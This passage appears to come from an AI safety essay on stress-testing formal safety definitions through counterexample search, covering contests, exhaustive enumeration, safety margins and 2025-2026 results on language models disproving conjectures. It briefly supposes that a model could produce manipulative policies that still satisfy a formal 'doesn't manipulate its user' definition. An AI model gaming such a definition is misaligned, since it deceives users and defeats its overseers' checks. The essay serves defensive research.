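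Independent attackers who are rewarded for success should also find more counterexamples. In the programming contests, other people broke some faulty programs that had passed all the organizers' tests. Sinha and colleagues prioritized these programs in their collection. ARC's contest paid for new strategies that might solve ELK. A contest to test a safety definition could instead pay for false passes, and it would work best if entrants submitted their cases before seeing one another's.

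Testers can examine every case if there are few enough. Suppose there are three variables in a fixed causal order, and each can be 0 or 1. The first has 2 possible starting values, the second can depend on the first in 4 ways, and the third can depend on the other two in 16 ways, which gives 128 cases. Someone could read through them in an afternoon, and one of them has the structure of the gang case. Such a search has a detection power of 1 for flaws that appear in those cases, as long as the reader notices that the verdict is wrong, which someone who pictured only machines would have missed in the gang case.

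*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* gives a method for listing every actual cause in a given model. This would help testers see all of a definition's verdicts, but they would still have to decide which are wrong.

A theorem covers every case in its model, including those that nobody has imagined, so testers can concentrate on its assumptions and on what the formula means. Having several arguments for safety that don't all rely on the same assumptions also helps. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests a "safety margin", the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one argument still holds. If three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, the margin is 1. He warns that people can inflate this number by accepting weak arguments.

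### AI systems as finders of counterexamples

In early 2025, language models were poor at finding counterexamples. Sinha and colleagues collected incorrect programs, removed those that random tests could break or that were written as bait, and asked leading models to break the remaining 324. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for fewer than 9%, although it could solve an estimated 48% of the problems itself, based on its contest rating. Giving it a correct program for comparison raised its score only to 9.3%. A definition would be hardly more credible after surviving a search that had a 9% chance of finding a counterexample if one existed.

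Models in 2026 are much better at finding counterexamples, at least in mathematics. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI agents from a team at Peking University constructed and formally verified a counterexample to the Anderson conjecture, after mathematicians had failed to find one for over a decade. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that people claim AI has disproved this year. One is the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes, is a nonzero constant. The reported counterexample is an explicit map, so others can check it by calculation. If it is correct, 87 years without a counterexample were much weaker evidence for the conjecture than they seemed.

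Some of these successes depended on a strong hint. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about points exactly one unit apart, four mathematicians used its ideas to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over $\mathbb R$ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) shows that a public model released before the mathematicians' proof could also have disproved the sum-product conjecture. But a key prompt included the OpenAI model's proof and an instruction to use the same approach on the new conjecture. Someone testing a safety definition usually doesn't know whether it has a flaw, let alone which method would reveal it.

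AI systems also propose counterexamples that don't work. One of the ten disproofs is allegedly invalid because the AI used a group with a property that the conjecture rules out. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* therefore recommends using language models to generate candidates and specialized tools to verify them. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to find a counterexample by informal reasoning and then formally prove that it works. It reports that both steps are still difficult for the models.

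This progress weakens the evidence from older searches for counterexamples to safety definitions. A definition that survived human testers in 2020 is worth testing again with current models. Using these models also reduces the gap in ability between the tester and the intended optimizer, though they may still be much weaker than the systems some definitions are for.

Checking the results is harder than in mathematics. A model could produce thousands of policies that satisfy a formal definition of "doesn't manipulate its user", but no proof checker can determine which are manipulative. People would have to judge them, and they might miss the same subtle manipulation they had failed to imagine. AI search can help more directly in comparing two formulas, such as the warehouse robot's shutdown rule and its restatement, because people then need to judge only the cases where they disagree.
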